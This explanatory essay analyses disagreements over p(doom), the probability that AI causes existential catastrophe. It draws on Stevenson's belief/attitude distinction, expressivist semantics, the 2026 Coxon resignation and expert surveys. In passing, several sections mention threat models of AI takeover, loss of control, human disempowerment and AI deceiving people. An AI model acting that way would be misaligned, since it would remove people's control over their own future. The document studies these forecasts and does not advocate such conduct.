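# Belief and Attitude in Disputes over p(doom)

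## Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. People usually give it as a single percentage, and these vary widely. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published by the news outlet Axios in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the figure at 99.99%. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has put it at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, whom the press calls a godfather of AI, told CNN in August 2026 that the chance was between 10% and 20%. Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, gave no number but considered the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Only Hinton's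 figure is dated, so some of the others may have changed. Speakers also use "doom" to mean different things, from human extinction to a loss of control over society.

People who disagree about p(doom) often also disagree about whether to pause AI development, regulate it or carry on. In many cases the second disagreement may follow from the first. Someone at 99.99% wants to stop, someone at a fraction of a percent does not, and they would agree on policy if they agreed on the odds. But people can also share an estimate and want opposite policies, or sign the same petition despite wildly different estimates.

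Philosophers and statisticians call a degree of belief in a claim a credence, measured from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A person with a credence of 0.2 in a catastrophe considers it as likely as drawing the red ball at random from an urn that holds one red ball and four white ones. Two people have a credal disagreement when they give different credences to the same event under the same assumptions. A p(doom) figure appears to be a credence, so people who give different figures appear to have a credal disagreement. It is harder to say how much of the wider dispute this explains, but a distinction from mid-twentieth-century moral philosophy helps in examining the question.

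### Stevenson's distinction

Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) was an American philosopher and a leading defender of emotivism, the theory that moral language serves largely to express attitudes and to influence the attitudes of others. He wanted to know what people are doing when they argue about whether something is good or right, and whether science could settle such arguments. His answer depended on an ambiguity in the word "disagreement". He explained it most plainly in "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", an essay written in 1941, published in 1948 and reprinted in his *Facts and Values* (1963).

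Two people disagree in belief when one believes a claim, the other believes something incompatible with it, and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged. Two doctors who differ about the cause of an illness disagree in this way. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours something, the other disfavours it or favours it less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. An attitude here is any psychological disposition to be for or against something, such as love, hate, approval or disapproval. According to the essay, opposed attitudes cannot both be satisfied, just as opposed beliefs cannot both be true.

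An earlier paper has the homeliest illustration. Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), imagined two people planning an evening out. One says "Let's go to a cinema to-night", and the other would rather hear the symphony. Each keeps pressing. Neither has said anything false, and they may have no quarrel about any fact, yet in a perfectly ordinary sense they disagree. (In 1937 he called this "disagreement in interest". He later changed "interest" to "attitude" because he thought the word clearer, with no change of doctrine.)

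A dispute can be about attitudes without being a disagreement in attitude. If one person believes that most voters will favour a proposed tax and another doubts it, they disagree in belief about voters' attitudes, but they may both support the tax or both oppose it. The same is true of two analysts who disagree about whether the public would accept a pause in AI development.

Stevenson's definitions of disagreement require that at least one person wants to change the other's mind, a condition later philosophers have questioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* entry reports Michael Ridge's worry that two people can disagree without knowing that the other exists. The entry responds by distinguishing the state of disagreement from the activity of disagreeing, and reads Stevenson as interested mainly in the activity. For p(doom), the state is often what matters,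 since most of the people whose figures are listed side by side are not talking to each other. Conflict over a pause does not depend on anyone wanting to argue, because governments cannot both impose a pause and not impose it. This fits an account of moral disagreement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* entry attributes to some later theorists, in which people disagree when their desires cannot both be satisfied and therefore push them towards different actions.

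Stevenson's definition of disagreement in belief needs a small change to cover probabilities. He wrote of people who believe a claim or believe its denial. Someone at 10% and someone at 30% both believe, in the everyday sense, that no catastrophe will happen. Under a literal reading of his definition, they therefore have no incompatible beliefs about whether it will happen, even though they differ about how likely it is. If we treat belief as a matter of degree, a difference in credence counts as a disagreement in belief even when both parties are on the same side of 50%.

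### Which facts matter, and when the argument stops

Most real arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In the main example of Stevenson's 1948 essay, a union representative says a company's workers ought to earn more, and the company's representative says they ought not to. They disagree in attitude because one favors higher wages and the other opposes them. They may well disagree in belief too, about how far the cost of living has risen or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Stevenson argued that the disagreement in attitude nonetheless governs the whole exchange.

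Disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant to a dispute. Suppose the company in a wage dispute points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union will dismiss this even if it is true, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants now. A factual claim is relevant only if accepting it might change someone's attitude. People who argue about AI risk use the word "crux" for a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. Cruxes vary from person to person. In a dispute about pausing AI development, whether AI systems will soon be able to do AI research unaided may decide the matter for one party and be a side issue for the other. The two could then agree on the answer, and only one of them would change position on the pause.

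This notion of relevance is psychological, and Stevenson's colleague Richard Brandt thought it was far too broad. A man might turn against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club, and Brandt complained in 1950 that Stevenson's account makes this consideration as ethically relevant as any other. Stevenson replied, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that he was trying to understand what moves people, and that to declare what ought to move them is to make a further ethical judgment. The reply seems fair as far as it goes, but it leaves a caution for anyone looking for cruxes, because the fact that would change a person's mind about a pause may have nothing to do with the danger of AI.

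Attitudes also determine when the argument is over. If the company comes to favour the higher wage while still disputing the cost-of-living figures, the union will stop arguing about the figures. But if the two sides agree on every fact raised so far and still want different wages, neither will feel that they have settled anything. They may look for new facts, play on each other's emotions, or agree to arbitration because even a bad ruling seems better than deadlock. The same is true in politics, though people preoccupied with p(doom) can miss it. A coalition in favour of a pause could include members with a p(doom) of 5% and others with a p(doom) of 95%, and as long as they want the same law, they have no practical need to reconcile their forecasts.

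### How far evidence can reach

Stevenson thought evidence had a large role even in arguments governed by attitudes, because what people want depends a good deal on what they believe. A child who wants to touch a live coal stops wanting to after learning that it burns. In the cinema example, the first speaker mentions that Greta Garbo is in the film, hoping to win over a companion who admires her. The companion answers that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Anyone could check either statement, and either might end the dispute. Stevenson described the disagreement in interest in such cases as "rooted in disagreement in belief". He held that people who disagree would often stop if they knew exactly what they were arguing about and what would come of it.

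The link Stevenson had in mind between belief and attitude is causal. Someone who says "Close the door" and adds "We'll catch cold" has given a reason, but the command does not follow from the remark as a conclusion follows from evidence. Similarly, no value of p(doom) implies that a pause is right. Listeners have to care about the outcome, and weigh it against the drawbacks of a pause, before the number affects what they want. Oya (2019), in *Classical Emotivism*, an overview of Stevenson's ethics, lists several ways in which factual reasons can shift an attitude. One can show that an opponent's position is inconsistent, expose the motives behind it, or point to consequences that both parties already judge alike. Warnings about AI rely heavily on the last method. Almost nobody favours human extinction, so a speaker who persuades an audience that some course of action is likely to cause it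 has gone most of the way towards turning them against that action.

If every disagreement in attitude were rooted in belief, people who shared a complete knowledge of the facts would all want the same things. Stevenson thought that nobody knew this to be so. He argued that it is logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, make no error of reasoning, overlook no evidence, and still want different things because of temperament, early training or social position. In the 1948 essay he declined to say how likely that was. He did say that anyone who claims science can always settle disputes over values must assume that science can always produce complete agreement in belief, and that such agreement always leads to agreement in attitude. He was happy for people to proceed as though this were true, since those who do so keep looking for the factual differences between them and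 sometimes find them. But the assumption is a psychological hypothesis that still needs evidence, and he called it "nothing more, for present knowledge, than a heuristic maxim".

Stevenson's examples illustrate how people could agree about the facts and still disagree in attitude. In the 1937 paper, two men argue about whether a public dole would be good. One is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold, or one is poor and out of work and the other is rich. Stevenson asked whether they might still disagree after learning every consequence of the dole, and he plainly thought they might. *Ethics and Language* (1944) has an example closer to the subject of risk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. John's mother worries about the dangers of football and does not want him to play. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. Invented cases like these establish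 that such a disagreement is conceivable, but they cannot show how common it is, and Stevenson did not claim otherwise. Even so, the suggestion that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution was unwelcome in the 1940s, and according to the same encyclopedia it was apparently why Yale denied him tenure.

For AI, the assumption about what science can deliver looks like the weaker of the two. The parties to the wage dispute can look up the cost of living, but there is no record of how often the arrival of very powerful AI ends in catastrophe, and as Scribner observes, no scientific method exists for determining the odds. Evidence does accumulate about what AI systems can do and how they behave in tests, but well-informed people may still disagree widely about the probability when they have to choose a policy. So even if a dispute over a pause were rooted entirely in belief, evidence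 might not resolve it in time.

Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts, would describe the leftover disagreement differently. On their view, the two men who know everything about the dole's effects still disagree in belief, about whether the dole is good. Applying Stevenson's distinction to AI does not require deciding whether the realists are right. Realists and emotivists can both ask the practical question, which is whether a dispute would continue if both sides agreed on the empirical facts about what AI will do and what a given policy would change.

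Stevenson held that when people agree on the facts and still disagree, no rational method remains for settling the dispute, but there is still a "way". In his example, a sympathetic man can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that a cold one comes to see life differently and acquires a sympathy he lacked. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this spreading of feeling from one person to another, since he thought that people's characters grow through such contact. Oya adds other means that Stevenson recognised, including material rewards and punishments, public demonstrations, and what he called persuasive definitions, which give a familiar word a new meaning while keeping its emotional charge. Someone who says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, and has nothing to do with grammar or literary allusions, is trying to shift the listener's admiration from those accomplishments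 to sensitivity. An advocate of a pause does the same by saying that true progress is progress people live to enjoy, and so does an opponent who says that real safety means getting there before one's rivals.

### Two people and a pause

Two hypothetical people, Ines and Tomas, are arguing about whether governments should halt the training of more powerful AI systems for two years. They have agreed on what would count as a catastrophe, by what date, and under what policy, so their credences are about the same event.

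Stevenson pointed out in *Ethics and Language* that agreement and disagreement in belief and in attitude can combine in four ways. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* entry illustrates this with two medical researchers. They may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment would work. Or they may agree about what each of two treatments would achieve but disagree about which of two diseases should get the limited money. They may also disagree in both ways or in neither. The table below substitutes credence in catastrophe for belief and preferred action for attitude.

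| | Same preferred action | Different preferred actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same credence** | Both say 10% and both want the pause. They have nothing to argue about. | Both say 10%. Ines wants the pause and Tomas wants to continue. A difference in p(doom) cannot explain their quarrel. |
| **Different credences** | Ines says 50%, Tomas says 5%, and both want the pause. They can debate the forecast, but the policy argument is over. | Ines says 50% and wants the pause. Tomas says 5% and wants to continue. The forecast may explain the quarrel, or may only accompany it. |

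When Ines and Tomas both say 10% and want different things, they may still disagree in belief as well as in attitude, because a case for or against a pause rests on many other beliefs. Tomas may think that rival countries would ignore the halt, that it would delay medicines that could save a great many lives, or that two years would be too short for safety research to achieve anything. If Ines disputes any of this, they disagree in belief, and evidence could help resolve the dispute. Their disagreement starts to resemble the one between John and his mother only when they agree on those matters too. Even then, new evidence about the risk itself could change what they want. Tomas might support a pause if evidence raised both their estimates to 60%, and Ines might drop the idea if evidence lowered them to one in a million.

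The case in which they differ on everything most resembles public argument about p(doom), and it is the most ambiguous. Another of Stevenson's examples, also in the encyclopedia, suggests how to analyze it. A chess expert opens weakly against a novice. Perhaps the expert believes that the move is strong, or perhaps the expert is being kind. An onlooker can separate the explanations by imagining that the expert's desire to win changes while the expert's beliefs stay fixed, and then the reverse. The same test for Tomas is to imagine his credence rising from 5% to 50% while his values and other beliefs stay the same. If he would now support the pause, the forecast was a crux for him, and his opposition was rooted in a belief about the risk. If he would still want to continue, the 5% was not what kept him from supporting the pause, even if he cited it often.

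We can ask Ines the same question in reverse, and her answer need not mirror his. Suppose Tomas would support the pause if he thought the chance of catastrophe was 50%, while Ines would still support it at 5% because she considers even that risk intolerable. Their dispute would end if evidence persuaded them both of the 50% figure, but not if it persuaded them both of the 5% figure. Whether the facts can settle such a dispute therefore depends partly on what the facts turn out to be. People can also be wrong about what would change their minds, so an answer given in advance is only a prediction.

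All this assumes that Ines's 50% and Tomas's 5% are sincere reports of how likely each thinks a catastrophe is. In the CNN interview that Scribner quotes, Hinton said that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". A gut feeling can include dread, hope, or a wish that other people would take the matter more seriously, as well as an estimate, so a stated probability may express more than a credence. Stevenson left open a question that also applies to people who argue about AI: how much of their dispute would end if they could get the evidence and agreed on what it showed?

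## What a person expresses by stating a probability of doom

In September 2026 one stated probability of doom reached an unusually large audience. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030 (quoted in Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

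Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people want, answered him the same day. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes the reply. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on the way to one. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, adds that he thought current models posed little risk but worried that AI systems would build better AI systems until one was superintelligent.

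The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post within five days, against 6 million for a well-known safety resignation at OpenAI in 2024. Some readers took Hubinger's number literally and rejected it. The computer engineer Bryan Cantrill, in The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), calculated that it would give a newborn a better than one in ten chance of being killed by AI before middle school. (Cantrill also credits the figure to Coxon, but it was Hubinger's.) He objected that engineering takes work in the physical world as well as intelligence, that robots cannot do this work today, and that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that other AI disasters, such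 as attacks on critical infrastructure, deserved debate.

Other critics objected to the number itself, or to the motive for giving it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that a percentage implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thought extinction warnings could also advertise the technology's power. Ball thought that arguing about probabilities missed the point, because the AI industry had imposed the whole story.

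These critics answer different claims. Cantrill argues about AI, Gold about evidence, and Serazio about the purpose of such warnings. Philosophers of language disagree about what a person does by saying that there is a 10% chance of something, and which critics have a reply to Hubinger depends on the answer.

### Three readings of the number

On the simplest reading, people who state a probability of doom are describing their own minds. Hubinger's figure then means "My credence that AI will kill all humans within ten years is above 0.1", and only facts about Hubinger can make it true or false. Part of his post does report beliefs, because it confirms Coxon's claim about what AI researchers believe, a claim that would be true even if AI were harmless.

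Many people have doubted that those who warn of extinction from AI believe what they say. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, lists their suspicions that the warnings were a campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to raise AI companies' share prices. Some thought the warnings had to be insincere because anyone who believed them would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Goedecke replies that people in this circle have published the same fear since at least 2008, when the subject sounded like science fiction. This is good evidence that they are sincere, though it has no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone.

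If the number is a self-report too, two people who give different numbers aren't disagreeing. Suppose that by "not worth discussing" Lambert means a chance of less than 1%. If Hubinger is reporting a credence above 10% and Lambert is reporting one below 1%, both reports can be true, just as two people can both be right when they give their own heights. Yet Lambert grants that many employees of the leading companies genuinely hold views like Coxon's. He accepts what they say about themselves and still thinks they are wrong, so he must be rejecting something else. Stevenson argued in the same way in his 1937 paper on ethics that "good" cannot simply mean "desired by me", because two people could then never disagree about what is good.

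Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but in conversation those words usually soften a claim without changing what it is about. If someone says "I think the museum is shut on Mondays", anyone who disagrees would naturally reply that it is open.

The contradiction returns if the number describes something outside the speaker, such as an objective chance. The probability that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour is a chance of this kind, and it does not depend on what anyone thinks. But human extinction by 2036 may not have such a chance. If the laws of nature fix the whole future, then on the usual view its chance is already 0 or 1, and everyone who gives a figure in between is wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects on more practical grounds. He denies that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the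 risk depends on what developers and societies do. A chance can depend on choices, as a driver's chance of crashing depends on speed, but a single figure for a whole decade then has to include a guess about what everyone will choose.

Alternatively, a person might use the number to state how strongly the evidence supports the prediction. Gold thinks most non-technical people hear it this way when it comes from the head of alignment science. He points out that epidemiologists in the COVID debates could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, while nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Shendruk draws the same contrast with weather forecasts and aviation safety records. If Hubinger was claiming that the evidence yields a figure above 10%, these objections are very damaging.

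However, people who give such numbers often talk about them in ways that don't fit this reading. When Geoffrey Hinton gave CNN his figure, he also said, as Scribner reports, that anyone who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". In September, after Hubinger's post, he told the BBC that a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable" and, according to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Someone could hardly add this if they were stating what the evidence supports.

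It is also unclear whose evidence would count. If each speaker means their own, an Anthropic researcher who has seen unpublished results and an outsider who has not could state different probabilities and both be right, so again they would not contradict each other. If they mean all the evidence that anyone has, neither is well placed to say what it supports.

The philosophers Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss have developed a third approach. In "Bayesian Expressivism" (2012), Yalcin argues that someone who calls rain probable expresses a credence rather than describing one. Similarly, a person who says "It's raining" expresses a belief about the weather without mentioning any belief. On this expressivist reading, Hubinger expresses his opinion about extinction, and his remark is still about extinction.

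Let E be the event that AI kills all humans by September 2036, and let P be a possible state of opinion, which assigns a probability to every claim. Hubinger's statement corresponds to the set of all P for which P(E) > 0.1. A sceptic's "less than 1%" corresponds to the set for which P(E) < 0.01. A person accepts a statement when their own state of opinion is in its set. The two sets have no members in common, so nobody can coherently accept both statements. The statements therefore conflict, even though neither is about anyone's psychology.

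The notation also helps identify who disagrees with whom. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% falls inside Hubinger's set, so he could endorse the post as it stands. Some forecasts contradict Hubinger even though they aren't about extinction. Harford cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a forecasting project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasts put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10% must also put the chance of it killing a billion people by 2050 above 10%, because the first event would include the second.

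Yalcin's best-known argument, from a 2007 paper, concerns what people can suppose. Adapted to AI, it compares two sentences. "Suppose AI will kill everyone by 2036, and Tomas thinks there is only a 1% chance of it" is easy to follow. "Suppose AI will kill everyone by 2036, and there is only a 1% chance of it" is much harder to make sense of. If the second sentence only reported someone's credence, it should be as easy as the first. It should also be easy if it were about objective chance or evidence, since unlikely things happen and evidence can mislead. Some listeners can make sense of it by imagining dice, so "chance" probably refers to objective chance sometimes.

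A speaker who expresses a credence still needs to give reasons for it. Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that credences can amount to knowledge. A doctor, for example, can know that a patient probably has flu without knowing whether the patient has it. Gold and Shendruk can therefore restate their complaint. They could say that Hubinger does not know that extinction is more than 10% likely, and that experts should not voice such opinions to a public that will assume they do know. This version of the complaint seems just as strong. The expressivist reading also fits Hinton's description of these numbers as gut feelings. A gut feeling that something is likely is a credence with little support. It may be a poor guide, but it is still a feeling about AI that other people can share or reject.

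### Two senses of "attitude"

Philosophers use "attitude" for any mental stance towards a claim, including belief, doubt, hope and fear. Stevenson used the word more narrowly, for being in favour of something or against it. The two uses are easy to confuse here because "expressivism" is also a name for theories of ethics like Stevenson's. Even if statements of p(doom) express attitudes in the broad sense, it does not follow that disputes over p(doom) are disputes over what to do. That inference relies on Stevenson's sense, in which a disagreement in attitude is a conflict over what people want.

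The attitude Yalcin means is a credence. Suppose Ines and Tomas, the two people arguing about a pause, dread extinction equally and share all their other values. If she says 50% and he says 5%, they still disagree, because no one could coherently hold both credences. In Stevenson's terms, this is a disagreement in belief, if we allow that belief comes in degrees.

Since the 1920s, many philosophers have measured a person's credence by the bets the person would accept, which makes it partly a disposition to act. But a credence produces action only in combination with desires. Two people who both think the chance of rain is 30% may differ over whether to carry an umbrella, because one minds getting wet more.

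### Whether the number includes a recommendation

Hubinger's quoted words don't tell anyone to do anything, but many people heard an argument for stopping. This raises the question of whether that argument is part of what "10%" means in such a setting. Listeners regularly infer more from a remark than its words mean, and the philosopher Paul Grice proposed testing for this by asking whether the speaker can cancel the inference without contradicting the remark. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may get the window closed, but the guest could consistently have added "Leave the window open, though, I like the air". The request is therefore something the host infers. The guest couldn't cancel the meaning of the words in the same way, because "It's cold in here, and it isn't cold in here" is inconsistent.

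The sentence "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and we should carry on building it" may be reckless, but it is coherent, whereas "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and the chance is below 1%" contradicts itself. The recommendation to stop therefore comes from the context. People who announce a danger usually want to avoid it, and Hubinger was agreeing with a man who had just resigned in protest.

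Some people do take positions close to the one that sounds reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the risks serious, named loss of control among them, and argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He also argued that not building AI at all would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. paddo compares this with Coxon's suggestion that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the next day told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic.

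From this, paddo concludes that the disagreement between Coxon and Amodei "was never about the danger". That may be right, but a general statement of agreement does not show that they assign the same probability to doom, and their beliefs about other things may differ. Goedecke explains why someone who fears extinction might build AI anyway. Many researchers think that humanity needs a well-aligned superintelligence to survive in the long run, that somebody will build one regardless, and that whoever builds it first will be able to stop everyone else. Coxon could accept Hubinger's figure and still dispute all of these beliefs.

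Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* suggests an obvious reply, that anyone who believes in the risk and keeps building has gone badly wrong. That may be right, but the fault is moral. If "10%" already meant "stop", the title would be as empty as "if you think we should stop, we should stop". It is a substantial claim, which someone could deny without misusing any words, and it needs an argument about what risks a company may impose on other people.

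The word "doom" includes a judgment that the outcome is bad, so "There is a 10% chance of doom, and doom would be delightful" sounds like a misuse of English. Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans" is a description, although almost every reader will think the outcome it describes is bad. Neither phrase includes a judgment about whether to accept the risk.

Denying that a stated p(doom) implies a recommendation may still fail with an actual audience. *Varieties of doom* describes an imagined opponent who insists that anyone with a high p(doom) must want drastic controls. When the writer denies wanting them, the opponent tells the audience that the writer is a maniac willing to play Russian roulette with everyone's lives. The writer expected such exchanges and so chose to "politely decline" to state a p(doom) in public.

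### When alarm is the purpose

Someone could accept all of this and still find it pedantic, on the grounds that people say AI may kill everyone in order to frighten others into acting, and that the fright is what matters, whatever the words mean. This objection has some merit. Hubinger was supporting a public warning, and Cantrill observes that fear spread by experts travels much more readily than any evidence that comes after it.

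But a prank Cantrill confesses to in the same post shows what is wrong with the reply. In his first year at university, he and some friends went into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, yanked out cables and lost work in the week before finals. The students only wanted to cause alarm, and they succeeded because their listeners took them to be making a claim about the computers. The prank was shameful because that claim was false. If there had been a virus, the victims would have thanked them. Similarly, even if Hubinger had only wanted to alarm people, it would still matter whether his credence was reasonable.

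Listeners also disagree about the purpose of the alarm. Some hear a call to stop, others hear a campaign for regulation, and Serazio hears a sales pitch. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, thought no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply. Listeners can understand his sentence in the same way and still disagree about its purpose, so they do not find the purpose in the meaning of the words.

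Harford, an economist and columnist, lists several purposes that predictions serve. The most common is small talk, such as predicting that Arsenal will win the Champions League to start a conversation. Tom's Hardware used Hubinger's figure this way almost at once. A line under the headline of its article *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the figure to the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. Other predictions are meant to attract attention, and Harford thinks that "AI merchants" have attracted so much of it that people neglect nuclear war and pandemics. Predictions can also build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Finally, some predictions help people make decisions, especially where data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather.

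Harford tells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. The king first invited the astrologer to foretell his own death. To save himself, the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. Harford takes this as a reminder that prophecies are sometimes not attempts to predict the future at all. That is true of the astrologer, who may have had no opinion about the date, but his trick depended on Louis thinking the prediction might be true.

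A person who gives a number to make conversation or get attention may not have the credence that the number would normally express. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer, who worked for an AI safety organisation, used to have a p(doom) of 5% to 15% "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", without believing that any of the wilder outcomes was at all likely. Other people may give a number to show which side they are on, which survey researchers call expressive responding. In such cases, we can learn little about how far two people's beliefs differ by comparing their figures.

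Even a sincere and accurate number may be of little use for making decisions. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but did not think seriously about what sort of machine would provide it. They could have forecast demand perfectly without foreseeing that customers would want laptops and games consoles. Harford thinks the company should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. A government that accepted Hubinger's figure would be in a similar position, since the figure does not include how the extinction would happen or what would make it less likely.

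## Whether the two sides are estimating the same event

Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% contradicts a sceptic's figure of less than 1% only if both are about the same event. Hubinger specified an outcome (human extinction) and a deadline (ten years), but not what he assumed governments and AI companies would do in the meantime. When two people give different figures, they may have different outcomes, deadlines or policies in mind, and they may agree about AI much more than they appear to.

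### What counts as doom

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Someone who takes "doom" to mean extinction could truthfully report a p(doom) near zero even if they expect AI to kill almost everyone and keep a few thousand people alive to study. Someone else might expect humans to live comfortably under machines that no longer take orders, call that doom, and report 90%.

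*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* charts the separate probabilities that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once gave for several bad outcomes. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. He gave another 9% to most humans dying for other reasons connected with AI, such as a more destructive war, for a total of 20%. His broadest category, humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, came to 46% because it also includes takeovers that most people survive and mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome counts as doom. Four people who shared all his opinions could each report a different one of these numbers and seem to disagree.

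Estimates of p(doom) can also differ in which causes they count. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI is used to cause extinction or disempowerment in some other way at about 8%. The writer uses "p(doom)" only for the first figure. A reader who also counts people using AI to destroy the world would put the writer's p(doom) at around 10%.

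Surveys usually define their outcomes, but their thresholds differ widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. Forecasting tournaments with a threshold of around 800 million deaths have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. Saeri and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the stricter definition, which probably explains much of the gap, though the tournaments also asked different people.

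### Deadlines and the speed of progress

A later deadline can only raise a probability, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much difference this makes. It reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's existing population within five years.

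The panel answered under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' median forecasts were as follows.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

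The highest figure in the table is 125 times the lowest, although all the figures come from one panel and use the same definition of catastrophe. Under slow progress, moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the risk by 25. The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

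Estimates are much higher still for a less severe outcome. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Saeri and colleagues would count losses just above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a journalist could accurately report that experts think an AI catastrophe is more likely than not or quite unlikely, depending on the definition.

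People who accept every number in the table can also disagree about the overall risk because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Someone certain of rapid progress would put the risk by 2100 at 10%, and someone certain of slow progress would put it at 2%. The experts were far from certain about the speed. In an earlier wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they gave rapid progress by 2030 an average probability of 23% and slow progress 28%, which leaves about half for something in between. A disagreement about speed is a disagreement in belief, but the two people may agree completely about how dangerous any given AI system would be.

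Forecasts can also differ less over a longer time horizon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%, but their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer.

### What people assume about policy

Saeri and colleagues put their questions to the same experts twice, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline. The experts first assumed that governments and organisations would carry on as they were, then assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The estimate for competitive dynamics, in which a race between developers leads them to release unsafe systems, fell from 16.6% to 7%.

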